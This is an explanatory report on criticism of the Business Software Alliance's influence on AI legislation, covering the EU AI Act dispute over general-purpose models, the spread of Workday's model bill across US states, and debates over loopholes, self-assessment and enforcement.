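# Criticism of BSA's influence on AI legislation, and the replies

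## BSA, its proposals for AI law, and the dispute over the EU AI Act

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a Washington-based trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. It lobbies on artificial intelligence in US state legislatures, in Congress and in the European Union. Since 2021 it has argued in particular for laws on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, with separate duties for developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them.

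Consumer groups, civil liberties groups, unions and journalists say that industry-backed AI bills repeat one another from state to state, leave loopholes and provide for little enforcement. Only some of this criticism names BSA. Some of the best-known criticism is about one BSA member, the personnel-software company Workday, and its model bill for state legislators, and some is about the technology industry as a whole. In its defense, BSA can cite its public record of asking Congress for binding rules.

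### Members and money

BSA was founded in 1988 and became known for fighting software piracy, which it still does. In the year to September 2024, it directed about 3,200 actions against companies over unlicensed software, according to its *Form 990*, the annual return that US non-profits file with the tax authorities.

BSA's chief executive, Espinel (2023), listed 39 member companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday, in her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft was then the only member usually counted as "Big Tech", since Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta did not belong. In the German Bundestag's register of lobbyists, BSA reported having 48 members in June 2024. *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024) reported that OpenAI joined that July, and Espinel said in BSA's own announcement that the company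 would add "tremendous depth" to its advocacy. In July 2025, *BSA Releases AI Adoption Agenda* (Brody, 2025) still described BSA as the group of Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. That November, BSA (2025) welcomed five more companies, including the travel-technology firm Amadeus.

BSA's lobbying spending is modest by industry standards. On its tax return it reported $2.54 million of lobbying and political spending for the year to September 2024, about 16% of the $15.9 million it took in dues and under a tenth of its total revenue of $29.3 million. That sum covers every subject it lobbies on, from quantum computing to trade. Schyns (2023) put Big Tech's spending on lobbying Congress in 2021 at $70 million in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report highly critical of the industry. But BSA's members also lobby on their own account, and some value the association highly. Adobe pays BSA $875,000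 a year, nearly three times the next-largest trade group dues it states.

In its April 2026 federal lobbying filing, BSA named eight AI bills, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the SANDBOX Act (US Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2026). Filers must name the bills they lobby on but need not say whether they support or oppose them, so the sources for BSA's positions are its own papers and testimony.

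### What BSA has asked of lawmakers

The starting point is *Confronting Bias*, a voluntary framework that BSA published in June 2021 after a year of work with its members. Under it, a company would examine every stage of an AI system's life for ways unintended bias could enter, and record the risks and remedies in an impact assessment.

Espinel described those stages to the senators in September 2023. Bias can enter when designers choose what the system should predict, when they gather training data, when people label that data, and after release, when conditions become different from those in testing. Her example of a bad choice of target was an algorithm that hospitals used to identify patients in need of urgent care. Its designers had used past healthcare costs to estimate future need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs were lower, and the algorithm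 gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

Her main message was that voluntary practice would not do. Documents like BSA's framework had moved the debate forward, she said, but "they are not enough, and legislation is needed", and Congress should not wait. She asked for a law with three requirements:

- a risk management program, meaning a standing process, with named people responsible, for finding and reducing risks;
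- a yearly impact assessment for each high-risk use;
- a public certification by the company that it has done both.

She used "high-risk uses" to mean systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public places. The law would not cover software that predicts which font a user wants, or fills in a common form for later human review.

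Espinel's three requirements are more than an industry group has to ask for, and they count against the view that BSA simply opposes regulation. They are also modest, because the company examines its own product and vouches for the result. She did not ask for an independent audit or for rejected applicants to have the right to sue.

BSA took the same proposals to the states. Seventeen days after the hearing, its staff briefed the National Conference of State Legislatures. The slides, BSA's *AI Snapshot* (2023), covered the roles of developers and deployers, risk management programs and impact assessments. In *US* (2026), a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA still asked for federal rules based on risk and role, but it now wanted them to form a single national standard that would override the state laws.

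### Why the split of duties matters

BSA's *Impact Assessments*, a two-page policy paper, would require both the developer and the deployer of an AI tool to write an assessment. If a software vendor sells an employer a tool that ranks job applications, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The vendor's assessment covers the tool's intended purpose and known limits, the data used to train it, and how the vendor evaluated it before sale. The employer's assessment covers what it plans to use the tool for, what notice it gives to applicants and, "if applicable", how it evaluates and monitors the tool. Both describe the serious risks they can foresee and what they have done about them.

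Suppose the tool marks down applicants over fifty. The cause may lie in the training data, such as records from a firm that mostly hired recent graduates. In that case the vendor is the company in a position to find the fault, and it can fix it once for all its customers. Or the employer may have set a tool meant for sorting applications to reject the bottom half unread, and the vendor may never hear of it. BSA bases its case for separate duties on this difference in what each company can see, and on this point the case is sound. A law that held the vendor responsible for every setting its customers choose would require something the vendor cannot do.

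The same line also determines who pays. If the law requires the vendor to test for age bias, the vendor runs one test and spreads the cost over, say, five hundred customers. If the law requires employers to test, each of the five hundred must test a product whose inner workings it cannot inspect. An official or applicant who brings a case under the statute has to show that somebody broke an obligation in it, so if only the employer has that obligation, the vendor is not liable under that statute. BSA's members are mainly vendors, so they gain from each duty that legislators move from seller to buyer, whatever the merits of the move. This is why developers' liability became so contentious in Colorado.

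Often a third company is involved. The vendor may have built its ranking tool on a large language model that it rents from Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. BSA argued in 2022 that the maker of such a model should have no obligations under the EU's AI Act.

### The letter of September 2022

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring. Systems for high-risk uses, an estimated 10 to 15% of all AI, would have to pass a conformity assessment before sale, and most others would face light duties or none. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that people can put to many uses. Officials had thought such rules unnecessary because "only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns obtained. In 2022 the French government,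 which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed that the act cover general-purpose AI. Makers would have to assess conformity themselves, under requirements less strict than those for high-risk systems. Other governments wanted to exclude general-purpose AI altogether.

On 27 September 2022, BSA and nine other associations released a joint statement urging the EU institutions to reject these proposals (BSA 2022). The signatories argued that the change would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, since the risk of a model with no fixed use is not fixed either. They also said it would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. In *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison 2022), Matteo Quattrocchi, a BSA policy director, said duties should fall on "the entities best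 placed to mitigate challenges and concerns".

The earliest prominent criticism to name BSA came five months later from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research and campaign group that works to expose corporate influence on EU policy. Its summary, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, charges that technology companies had weakened the Act through years of direct pressure, "covert groups" and industry-funded experts. In the full report, Schyns wrote that the September letter was "pushed by" BSA, noted that Microsoft had created the association, and repeated an older accusation that BSA acted for Microsoft by getting small and medium-sized firms to back Big Tech's cause.

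Schyns's main source was Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms. He told Schyns that Big Tech had approached some firms in his network to sign the letter. The alliance had advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for them. Schyns explained that if the Act exempted the makers of general-purpose models, the small European companies that build products on those models would have to do the heavy compliance work. In the hiring example, the vendor would have to vouch for a model it had not trained.

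BSA replied that users "large and small" would lose access to useful tools, and that developers "large and small" would face requirements that were sometimes technically impossible to meet.

Both sides had a point, but they were talking about different small firms. A start-up that trained its own general-purpose model would have carried the new duties. Few did so in 2022 because, as Schyns noted, such models took so much data and hardware that mainly the large American companies built them. Far more small firms bought models than built them, and for these buyers Toffaletti's argument looks stronger than BSA's, unless the rules would have driven the models off the European market.

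The charge of deception is weaker against BSA, which put its own name at the top of a public statement, than against its co-signer Allied for Startups. That network campaigns in the name of young companies, but it was taking sponsorship from Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta when it signed the letter. Three members of the European Parliament complained about it and similar groups over a different law, and Schyns took the chapter title "covert misleading ways" from their complaint. Allied for Startups answered that it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would fall under the rules too. Toffaletti's complaint that firms were sought out to make the list of signatories look broader is fair, but he attributed the approaches to Big Tech, not to BSA.

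It is hard to say how much influence the letter had. In the same months, Google and Microsoft made the same case directly, as did the trade groups BusinessEurope and Digital Europe, and the US government sent the Council's Czech presidency a similar paper. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had reported with lobbyists by January 2023. Google had 28 and Microsoft 14; BSA was not in the top ten. Those figures are incomplete, because most members need not report meetings, and the Council, where the governments negotiate, requires no such reports from its diplomats.

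### What became of the demand

In December 2022 the Council put off the question of general-purpose AI, leaving the Commission to work out rules at least a year and a half later. Schyns called the expected delay "a win for Big Tech", but the industry's apparent win did not last. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, a group of AI researchers with 57 further signatories argued that the Act should cover these models across their whole life cycle and should not exempt their original developers.

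BSA's wording softened as the talks went on. In September 2023, BSA and its allies asked negotiators not to place strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). This was a smaller request than leaving those systems out of the Act. Pressure from the wider industry continued that November, when a group of information-technology associations objected, in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), to the unclear scope and definitions of the rules under discussion.

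The final Act put duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must, among other things, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, and those with the most powerful models have further duties on systemic risk. BSA therefore lost on its central demand of 2022, though not completely. The 2022 statement opposed high-risk obligations for general-purpose AI, and legislators wrote a separate set of duties for model makers instead of extending the high-risk rules to them. That is closer to what BSA could accept, but so many others pushed the same way that nobody can tell who deserves the credit.

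The dispute then moved to the details of implementing the Act, where BSA had somewhat more success. In early 2025 it asked the Commission to protect trade secrets in the template for training-data summaries and to drop obligations that went beyond the Act from the draft Code of Practice, a guide to compliance. When the final texts came out in July, BSA (2025) welcomed stronger protection for trade secrets and a closer fit with the Act, but still called the chapters on copyright and systemic risk burdensome. Corporate Europe Observatory saw the drafting of the Code as another case of capture. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the group accused Big Tech companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code.

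The Commission's guidelines use the amount of computation that went into training to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, despite BSA's objection. BSA (2025) had called this threshold arbitrary in May, noting that the EU's own AI Office expected to keep updating the figure. It wanted a test based on what a model can do and how much risk that creates. BSA argued that a company that adapts someone else's model should become a "provider", with a provider's duties, only if it significantly increases those capabilities and risks. Its example was a firm that adjusts a model to filter emails.

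The example is persuasive, and many of BSA's members adapt models for narrow uses. But BSA's complaint was that the threshold left companies unsure whether the law covered them, and its proposal does less to fix that, because experts may well disagree about a model's "core capabilities", while a company can count its computation. The final guidelines, published on 18 July, kept the threshold. The duties took effect fifteen days later, and BSA had good reason to complain that many companies could not tell whether they were covered until the guidelines appeared.

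In February 2026, BSA made the same argument about another document, a draft code on the Act's transparency rules. BSA (2026) wrote that the Commission should not "shift responsibilities to AI model providers where the Act does not assign them".

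## The charge that state AI bills were copied from an industry template

Critics in the United States went further than those in Brussels, charging that companies had supplied the text of AI bills as well as lobbied on them. The main evidence is *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, an investigation by the reporter Suzanne Smalley, published in The Record in March 2024. The template Smalley found was from Workday, which belongs to BSA, but she did not mention BSA.

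### Workday's draft

Smalley had obtained a model bill, marked confidential, that had apparently circulated widely among state lawmakers. Central parts of it closely resembled bills that legislators had introduced in the previous two months in New York, Washington, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Illinois and California. All six bills had almost the same line limiting the law to tools that a company had "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Critics regard this test as a loophole.

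Workday had been open about the campaign. Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. On 1 March 2024, another executive presented the company's ideas to a multistate group of legislators convened by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. Maroney told Smalley that Workday had sent him its model bill and that he had considered its ideas. In Washington State, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. When Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced California's bill, AB 2930, her press release quoted Morse as "pleased to have contributed to its development".

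Nobody seriously disputes that Workday helped shape some of these bills. It is less clear how the wording reached the other states. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. If that is right, legislators there probably took the wording from colleagues elsewhere. Morse did testify in Maryland, but nobody introduced a bill there.

State privacy laws had spread in a similar way. Smalley wrote that Amazon had helped write privacy legislation that became a model for several states. Maroney had sponsored Connecticut's privacy law, which many other states copied, partly through the same multistate group. The comparison shows how one company's wording could end up in states where it has no lobbyist, but it doesn't show who first wrote the wording in the AI bills.

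There is room for doubt on that point. In June 2023, Workday (2023) praised AB 331, the forerunner of AB 2930, for covering only tools that are the controlling factor in a decision, so the test was in a public bill nine months before Smalley's article. Workday may have suggested the test to the sponsor of AB 331, or may have copied it from the bill into its own draft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named a different source in *AB 2930* (2024), the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The *Blueprint* could explain the bill's principles, but would hardly explain any match with Workday's sentences.

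### BSA's part

Nobody has produced comparable evidence against BSA. *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, lists three model bills, none of them from BSA.

The nearest thing to bill text from BSA is a signed letter to Bauer-Kahan dated 9 April 2024. In it, BSA (2024) wrote that AB 2930 "aligns well" with its 2021 framework, then asked for many changes, some with exact wording for the bill. One proposed sentence would have let companies reuse an impact assessment made under another law if it had "a reasonably comparable scope and effect". BSA also wanted to narrow the definition of a consequential decision and remove the allocation of tasks at work from it. It argued that a tool that schedules shifts for fast-food workers should not face the same requirements as one that controls hiring.

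Trade associations routinely write such letters. This one also shows that matching text proves little about where an idea came from. In February, Connecticut's SB 2 already had a clause accepting assessments "reasonably similar in scope and effect". BSA may have taken the idea from Connecticut or from an older law, or it may have suggested the idea to Connecticut earlier.

In Connecticut, BSA had more direct access. Besides the multistate group, Maroney led a state working group that Culhane (2024), in *BSA's Meghan Pensyl on AI Legislation in CT and CO*, described as "loaded with tech figures". Its members included BSA, Amazon Web Services, the technology lobby TechNet and a former IBM executive, as well as AI researchers and experts from universities and law firms.

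After SB 2 was introduced, BSA (2024) said on 22 February that it looked forward to working with Maroney on the bill. On 22 April, Jenkins (2024), in *BSA Voices Concerns Over State AI Bills*, reported that BSA had written to Maroney about "significant concerns". The same day, Culhane (2024), in *Sen. Maroney Incorporates Feedback from BSA on AI Bill*, reported that Maroney said he had used feedback from industry representatives, including BSA. Two days later the state Senate passed SB 2, and BSA (2024) said the latest version took "a generally workable approach".

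The bargain may have been slower than it looks. BSA had written to Maroney on 29 February, the day of the public hearing, and if that was the letter with the "significant concerns", its change of mind took eight weeks. Maroney did not say which changes he owed to BSA, and one important change went against Workday's template. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) reported that the version that passed the Senate covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is a broader test than "controlling factor". BSA clearly had some influence on SB 2, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much.

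BSA did encourage states to follow one another. When Colorado took up SB 205, BSA asked legislators there to keep it aligned with SB 2, and in April it praised Maroney for promoting "consistency in how US states address AI". The best reason to include BSA in the charge is that it helped revise one state's bill and then recommended that bill to another state.

### The replies

Responding to the charge in April 2024, Matthew Lenz, BSA's senior director of state advocacy, told Jenkins that if people were calling these bills industry-friendly, that was "certainly news to us". The changes BSA was requesting in both states partly support him. But when Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 in February, BSA (2024) said that the bill's main provisions "reflect solutions put forth by BSA" and by enterprise software companies. Since BSA had claimed credit for the core of the bill, it had little reason to be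 surprised that others saw it as an industry bill.

Maroney replied that industry was spending heavily to defeat him. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) reports that he complained of articles accusing him and a Texas colleague of peddling "industry-written bills". He pointed to the Consumer Technology Association, which had taken out advertisements and built a website against the legislation. Less than two weeks later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2* (2024) urged the Connecticut House not to take up the bill that term.

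Business opposition does not settle who wrote the bill, because a bill can be a nuisance to employers and still suit the vendors who helped draft it. In California, Microsoft and Workday supported AB 2930, while the state Chamber of Commerce and other business associations opposed it. Many companies in such associations buy software but do not sell it. CBIA, a Connecticut business association, objected that an employer that bought hiring software off the shelf might have to tell each rejected applicant how much AI had contributed to the decision, and offer an appeal.

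Maroney's claim that he had worked with academics and civil society as well as industry is better supported. In a March 2025 coalition letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and its allies attacked a rival Connecticut bill because it relieved developers of nearly all responsibility. They asked legislators to improve and pass that year's SB 2 instead, as part of a "thoughtful multistate effort". They probably would not have written this about a bill they considered Workday's, though the 2025 SB 2 was a new bill in a new session.

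Both companies and legislators argued that states should have similar laws. Shavers said companies would struggle to comply with conflicting rules, and Morse warned that without a common model the whole effort could "collapse under its own weight". The argument is a good one for a vendor that sells one product in fifty states, but a common text written by a civil rights group would meet that need as well as Workday's. The argument also doesn't justify keeping the draft confidential.

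AB 2930 shows that Workday had some influence over the legislation, but that it was limited. Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, AB 331, would have let individuals sue, and dozens of business groups objected. He (2024) reported in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* that AB 2930 dropped this right and adopted some other changes from the groups' opposition letter. Workday endorsed the new bill. Later amendments led the company to move from "endorse" to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*, and Morse said this was "not an outcome we welcome". On 27 August 2024, BSA (2024) went further and opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, arguing that it still did not divide responsibilities clearly enough. The session ended without AB 2930 becoming law.

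Workday could therefore contribute to the first draft without controlling the final one. But Bauer-Kahan had told He that having Microsoft on board "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition", and by the same logic, losing the support of Workday and BSA must have made the bill harder to pass.

### Counting the copied sentences

Smalley compared a handful of bills. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a computer to compare the texts of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They worked for Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU is not neutral, because one of its lawyers criticized Workday's model in Smalley's article, but the researchers describe their method in enough detail for others to check it.

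They tested three model bills. Besides Workday's, these were the Online Civil Rights Act, published in December 2023 by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. The test had four steps:

1. Split every model and every bill into sentences, and ignore those of fewer than ten words.
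2. Compare each model sentence with the text of each bill, counting the characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. The measure looks for the best-fitting stretch of text, so it can find a copied sentence inside a longer clause.
3. Count the sentence as a match if the score is at least 80%. A sentence of 100 characters can have about 20 of them replaced and still pass.
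4. Call the bill "highly similar" to the model if at least ten of the model's sentences match.

The numbers of highly similar bills were:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three of the nine bills with wording close to Workday's text were in Illinois, two were in California, and one each was in New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. Four of the nine came from the two states where Workday said it had not lobbied.

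The result confirms Smalley's main finding but shows that it applies to few bills. Nine bills are 0.5% of the sample. That percentage understates Workday's influence, because most of the 1,804 bills address other matters, such as deepfakes, or set up task forces. Even compared with the 288 state bills that the researchers class as consumer protection and regulation of AI systems, nine is only about 3%.

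A model text from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, had spread at least as widely as Workday's, reaching Congress five times. Its lead of twelve to nine means little, since it is longer and has more sentences that can match. Legislators evidently copy from whoever offers them a usable text. Workday's model was unusual because the public could not read it until Smalley published it.

Press coverage and campaigning may partly explain the fall from five bills to one in 2025, as Pham and colleagues suggest. Their data stop in April, but the other two models did not decline over the same months, so the missing months are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Three of the similar bills date from 2023, and the researchers do not know whether the sponsors had seen Workday's draft or Workday had drawn on their bills.

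The researchers didn't test any BSA text, so their counts aren't evidence for or against BSA's influence. The same test would be hard to run on BSA's papers, which mostly describe what a law should require and rarely propose actual wording.

### Why the lists of states differ

Smalley named six states. The computer comparison also found six, but its list included Oklahoma, for HB 3835, instead of Connecticut, whose SB 2 did not pass the test. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, the researchers' Tech Policy Press article about the study, describes the Oklahoma bill as an addition to Smalley's six, which hides that Connecticut's had dropped out.

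They did not explain why SB 2 fell short, but one possible reason is that they used only the latest version of each bill. Their data source, Open States' *SB 2* (2024), lists five versions, the last from the Judiciary Committee in April, a month after Smalley's article. The February version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined an "automated decision tool" in nearly the same words as Workday. A later, 59-page substitute removed that definition but moved its key phrase into the definition of a high-risk system.

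The choice of version may have reduced SB 2's matches by one or two, but it probably does not account for the whole shortfall. Even in February, the sections that set out companies' duties used "high-risk artificial intelligence system" rather than "automated decision tool". Each such substitution lowers a sentence's score, even if the legal effect is the same. The researchers also cut bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around AI keywords. This is unlikely to have mattered much here, because "artificial intelligence" occurs in almost every paragraph of the sections on companies' duties.

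SB 2 probably shared Workday's central definition but fewer than ten of its sentences. Smalley had claimed only that "key language" matched. The definition matters most to the critics because it determines which companies the law covers. The study would not detect a bill that copied only that definition, so its count of nine is not an upper limit on Workday's influence.

*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, by the Communications Workers of America, a union, counts "Workday Bills" in at least eleven states: the study's six plus Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia. The union took the list from an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and does not explain what makes a bill a Workday bill. It was probably counting bills that take the same general approach, whatever their wording. On that basis, Colorado's bill could qualify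 because it resembles Connecticut's. But the same document also recommends Colorado's SB 24-205 as an example of pro-worker legislation.

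## The charge of loopholes and weak enforcement

Critics cared more about the effect of the "controlling factor" test than about who first wrote it. They said the test let a company decide for itself that the law did not cover it. They also objected that the bills of 2024 and early 2025 had companies assess their own systems and left enforcement to state attorneys general. BSA sided with Workday on assessments and enforcement. But in its April 2024 letters to legislators in California and Colorado, BSA did not ask for the "controlling factor" test, which critics knew from Workday's template.

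### How a company could exempt itself

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) made the objection most fully in its *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024). As introduced, Connecticut's SB 2 covered only AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a controlling factor in it. CDT pointed out that vendors almost always describe their products as aids to human judgment, and that employers always say a person has the final word, even where staff just accept what the software recommends. A vendor could therefore escape the law by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer by having someone sign off on the results.

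Only a company with a covered system had to tell people about it. An employer that decided its software was not a controlling factor could keep quiet about it, so neither rejected applicants nor the attorney general would have reason to suspect anything. CDT called this a catch-22 because nobody could contest the exemption without knowing about the tool, and exempt employers didn't have to reveal it.

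CDT also argued that the test was inconsistent with civil rights law, which generally applies when a forbidden consideration influenced a decision, even if it was not the controlling factor.

Workday told The Record that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and accountable for the result. This distinction matters because a recruiter who reads every application and treats the score as one opinion among several can catch the software's mistakes. But as CDT read the bill, a human who approved the output without thinking was enough. Even a sincere employer may misjudge whether AI controls a decision, since the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) cited research showing that AI output influences people more than they realize. Legislators could have removed the catch-22 by keeping Workday's distinction for the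 heavier duties while still requiring notice whenever software scored an applicant.

### One shortlist under different tests

Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applicants, and a recruiter approves the top 50 for interview without anyone reading the other 950 applications. The vendor must tell the employer about known risks of discrimination, and the employer must write an impact assessment and notify applicants, but only if this use of the software meets the test in the bill.

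Under the "controlling factor" standard, one could argue that the ranking controlled what happened to the 950 applicants. The vendor would answer that it sells an aid for recruiters, and the employer would say its recruiter could change the list. If they are right, or if nobody challenges them, they owe the applicants nothing under the bill, and the person ranked 51st never learns that a program ranked her.

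"Substantial factor" can give a different answer, depending on how legislators defined it. In testimony on Colorado's SB 205 in April 2024, CDT recommended the definition in Connecticut's revised bill, which it read as covering any use of AI that could alter the outcome, as the ranking plainly could. By contrast, HB 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), required the AI output to be the "principal basis" of the decision, and defined that term by the absence of human review or meaningful consideration. The recruiter's approval might therefore take the ranking outside the bill's scope.

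In Connecticut, CDT preferred a test covering any system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision. That test would apply even if the recruiter read all 1,000 applications and used the ranking only to break ties.

| Test | Recruiter approves the top 50, nobody reads the rest | Recruiter reads all 1,000 and uses the ranking to break ties |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling factor | Open to dispute, so the company can treat itself as exempt | Exempt |
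| Substantial factor, Connecticut's revised 2024 wording as CDT read it | Covered | Covered if a tie-break could change who gets an interview |
| Substantial factor, Virginia's 2025 wording | Depends on whether the approval counts as review | Exempt |
| Makes or assists in making | Covered | Covered |

The widest test is the hardest to evade, but it also covers many minor tools. When California legislators considered a later bill, AB 1018, BSA's representative objected that "tools that are used to assist human decision making" could cover a great deal of software. That objection is fair for a law that imposes heavy duties, but less fair for one that only requires telling applicants that the software exists.

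The best-known bills soon dropped "controlling factor". Connecticut's did so in April 2024. California's AB 2930 still had it that month, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but by June the bill used "substantial factor" instead. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association writing for an industry coalition, wanted legislators to narrow the new term. CDT criticized Colorado's draft, repeating its warning about disclaimers and rubber stamps almost word for word. The draft already said "substantial factor", but it still covered only tools developed and marketed, or modified, for that role.

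### BSA's own definitions

In its letter on AB 2930, BSA used the words "controlling factor" once, in an example about hiring software, and neither defended nor opposed the test. BSA did not object to "substantial factor" in Colorado. It also praised Connecticut's revised bill, which had the broader test, in *Connecticut AI Bill Takes Workable Approach* (2024).

BSA also tried to narrow the list of decisions the bills covered. Colorado's draft included decisions about the "availability, cost, or terms" of a service. BSA wanted the law to cover only decisions about whether a person is eligible for the service. Suppose a bank's software grants two people the same loan but charges one of them a higher rate. Colorado's draft would cover that decision, but BSA's wording probably would not. BSA explained in its California letter that "availability" might cover a tool that merely schedules medical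 appointments, which is a reasonable worry. But removing "cost" as well would exempt pricing decisions, which can seriously harm people.

In a letter on a Massachusetts bill, BSA (2025) proposed defining a deployer as a company that uses a high-risk system "to make consequential decisions", and defining developers to include companies that design a system "specifically intended" to be high-risk. In May 2026, BSA (2026) was still asking Colorado to focus on systems that "make" such decisions. It is unclear whether a system "makes" a decision when it ranks candidates and a recruiter approves the ranking. If "make" means deciding alone, BSA's version would exempt more systems than Workday's. Critics who attribute the "controlling factor" clause to BSA would be wrong, but they could fairly ask whether BSA's wording creates a similar loophole.

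### Self-assessment or an outside audit

Under these bills, companies do their own impact assessments. CDT told Connecticut's legislators that vendors had already published misleading ones. It said some vendors had done their own and seemed to have picked favorable data, while others had hired outside assessors but given them only part of the data. CDT wanted an assessor with full access to the system and no financial interest in the company. It took this definition of independence from the Lawyers' Committee's model bill.

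Two of CDT's other objections would apply even if the assessor were honest. SB 2 required companies to look for risks of discrimination but not to remove the ones they found. CDT also thought the bill's clause on reusing assessments, which resembled BSA's proposal for California, was looser than federal employment rules. Under those rules, an employer that defends a hiring test with a study of another job must show that the two jobs have substantially the same major tasks.

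Workday answered the demand for audits by calling impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". BSA made the argument at more length in Colorado. It said that companies already write such assessments in other fields, and that three state privacy laws, including Colorado's, already required them for some uses of personal data, so businesses could readily adapt the practice to AI. These precedents show that companies can do the work at bearable cost, but not that a company will report bias in a product it is trying to sell.

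BSA explicitly rejected outside audits in June 2025, after the New York State Senate passed the New York AI Act. BSA (2025), in a statement by Heather Curry, its senior director of state advocacy, said the bill would create "an extensive and unworkable third-party audit regime", but gave no reasons. BSA's California letter makes a better argument, about bias testing in general. A bank does not know its customers' genetic status, so it cannot test whether its software discriminates on that ground. An outside auditor would have the same difficulty, so the argument supports limiting what an audit must measure rather than letting the company do the measuring.

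### Lawsuits or the attorney general

"Most people expect that if they're discriminated against in employment that they can sue," Cody Venzke of the ACLU told The Record. They generally already can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who had been rejected for more than 100 jobs, was suing Workday in federal court without relying on any AI statute. He alleged that its software was more likely to reject applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40, and Workday said the case had no merit. A private right of action in the AI bills would also have let people sue over breaches of the bills' new duties, such as a failure to give notice. Without notice, an applicant may not know that software scored her, and she will then struggle to gather evidence of discrimination.

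Critics doubted that attorneys general could enforce the law alone. CDT warned that the attorney general's office was overburdened and had no special expertise in discrimination. It wanted Connecticut's human rights commission to enforce the law as well, under a statute that also lets victims sue. EPIC added that companies know how few cases attorneys general can bring, and that many will risk breaking the law. It also noted that all fifty states let consumers sue over unfair business practices. The 2025 version of SB 2 classed violations as unfair practices but barred consumers from suing over them.

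BSA consistently opposed private lawsuits. In a letter to Massachusetts legislators, it argued that different courts would read the same duty in different ways, while a single enforcer could give companies clear guidance. This argument has some force while a law is new and terms such as "reasonable care" have no settled meaning. However, an attorney general's cases also go to court. In the same letter, BSA asked legislators to remove the attorney general's power to make rules, which is the most direct way for an enforcer to tell companies what the law requires. BSA had told Colorado that it wanted the statute itself to make this clear. If a statute can be that clear, there is less reason to fear that courts will interpret it differently.

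BSA also tried to soften official enforcement in California. It supported a right to cure, which lets a company avoid a lawsuit by fixing the violation, and it opposed letting courts award attorney's fees. It wanted companies to have 30 days, not seven, to give an assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department. The longer deadline seems reasonable, but the right to cure is more doubtful. It suits violations such as missing paperwork, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the software has already rejected. CDT called it a "free bite at the apple", though EPIC was willing to accept it for a law's first year.

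### The evidence from New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the independent audit that critics wanted, but it defines the covered software narrowly and provides no private right of action. Since July 2023, employers that use covered hiring software have had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

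The law applies if a recruiter approves the software's top 50 applicants without reading their applications, because the recruiter is relying on the output alone. The law does not apply if the employer says that the ranking counts no more than work experience. As a result, one employer can need an audit while another using the same software does not.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested the law about five months after it took effect. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

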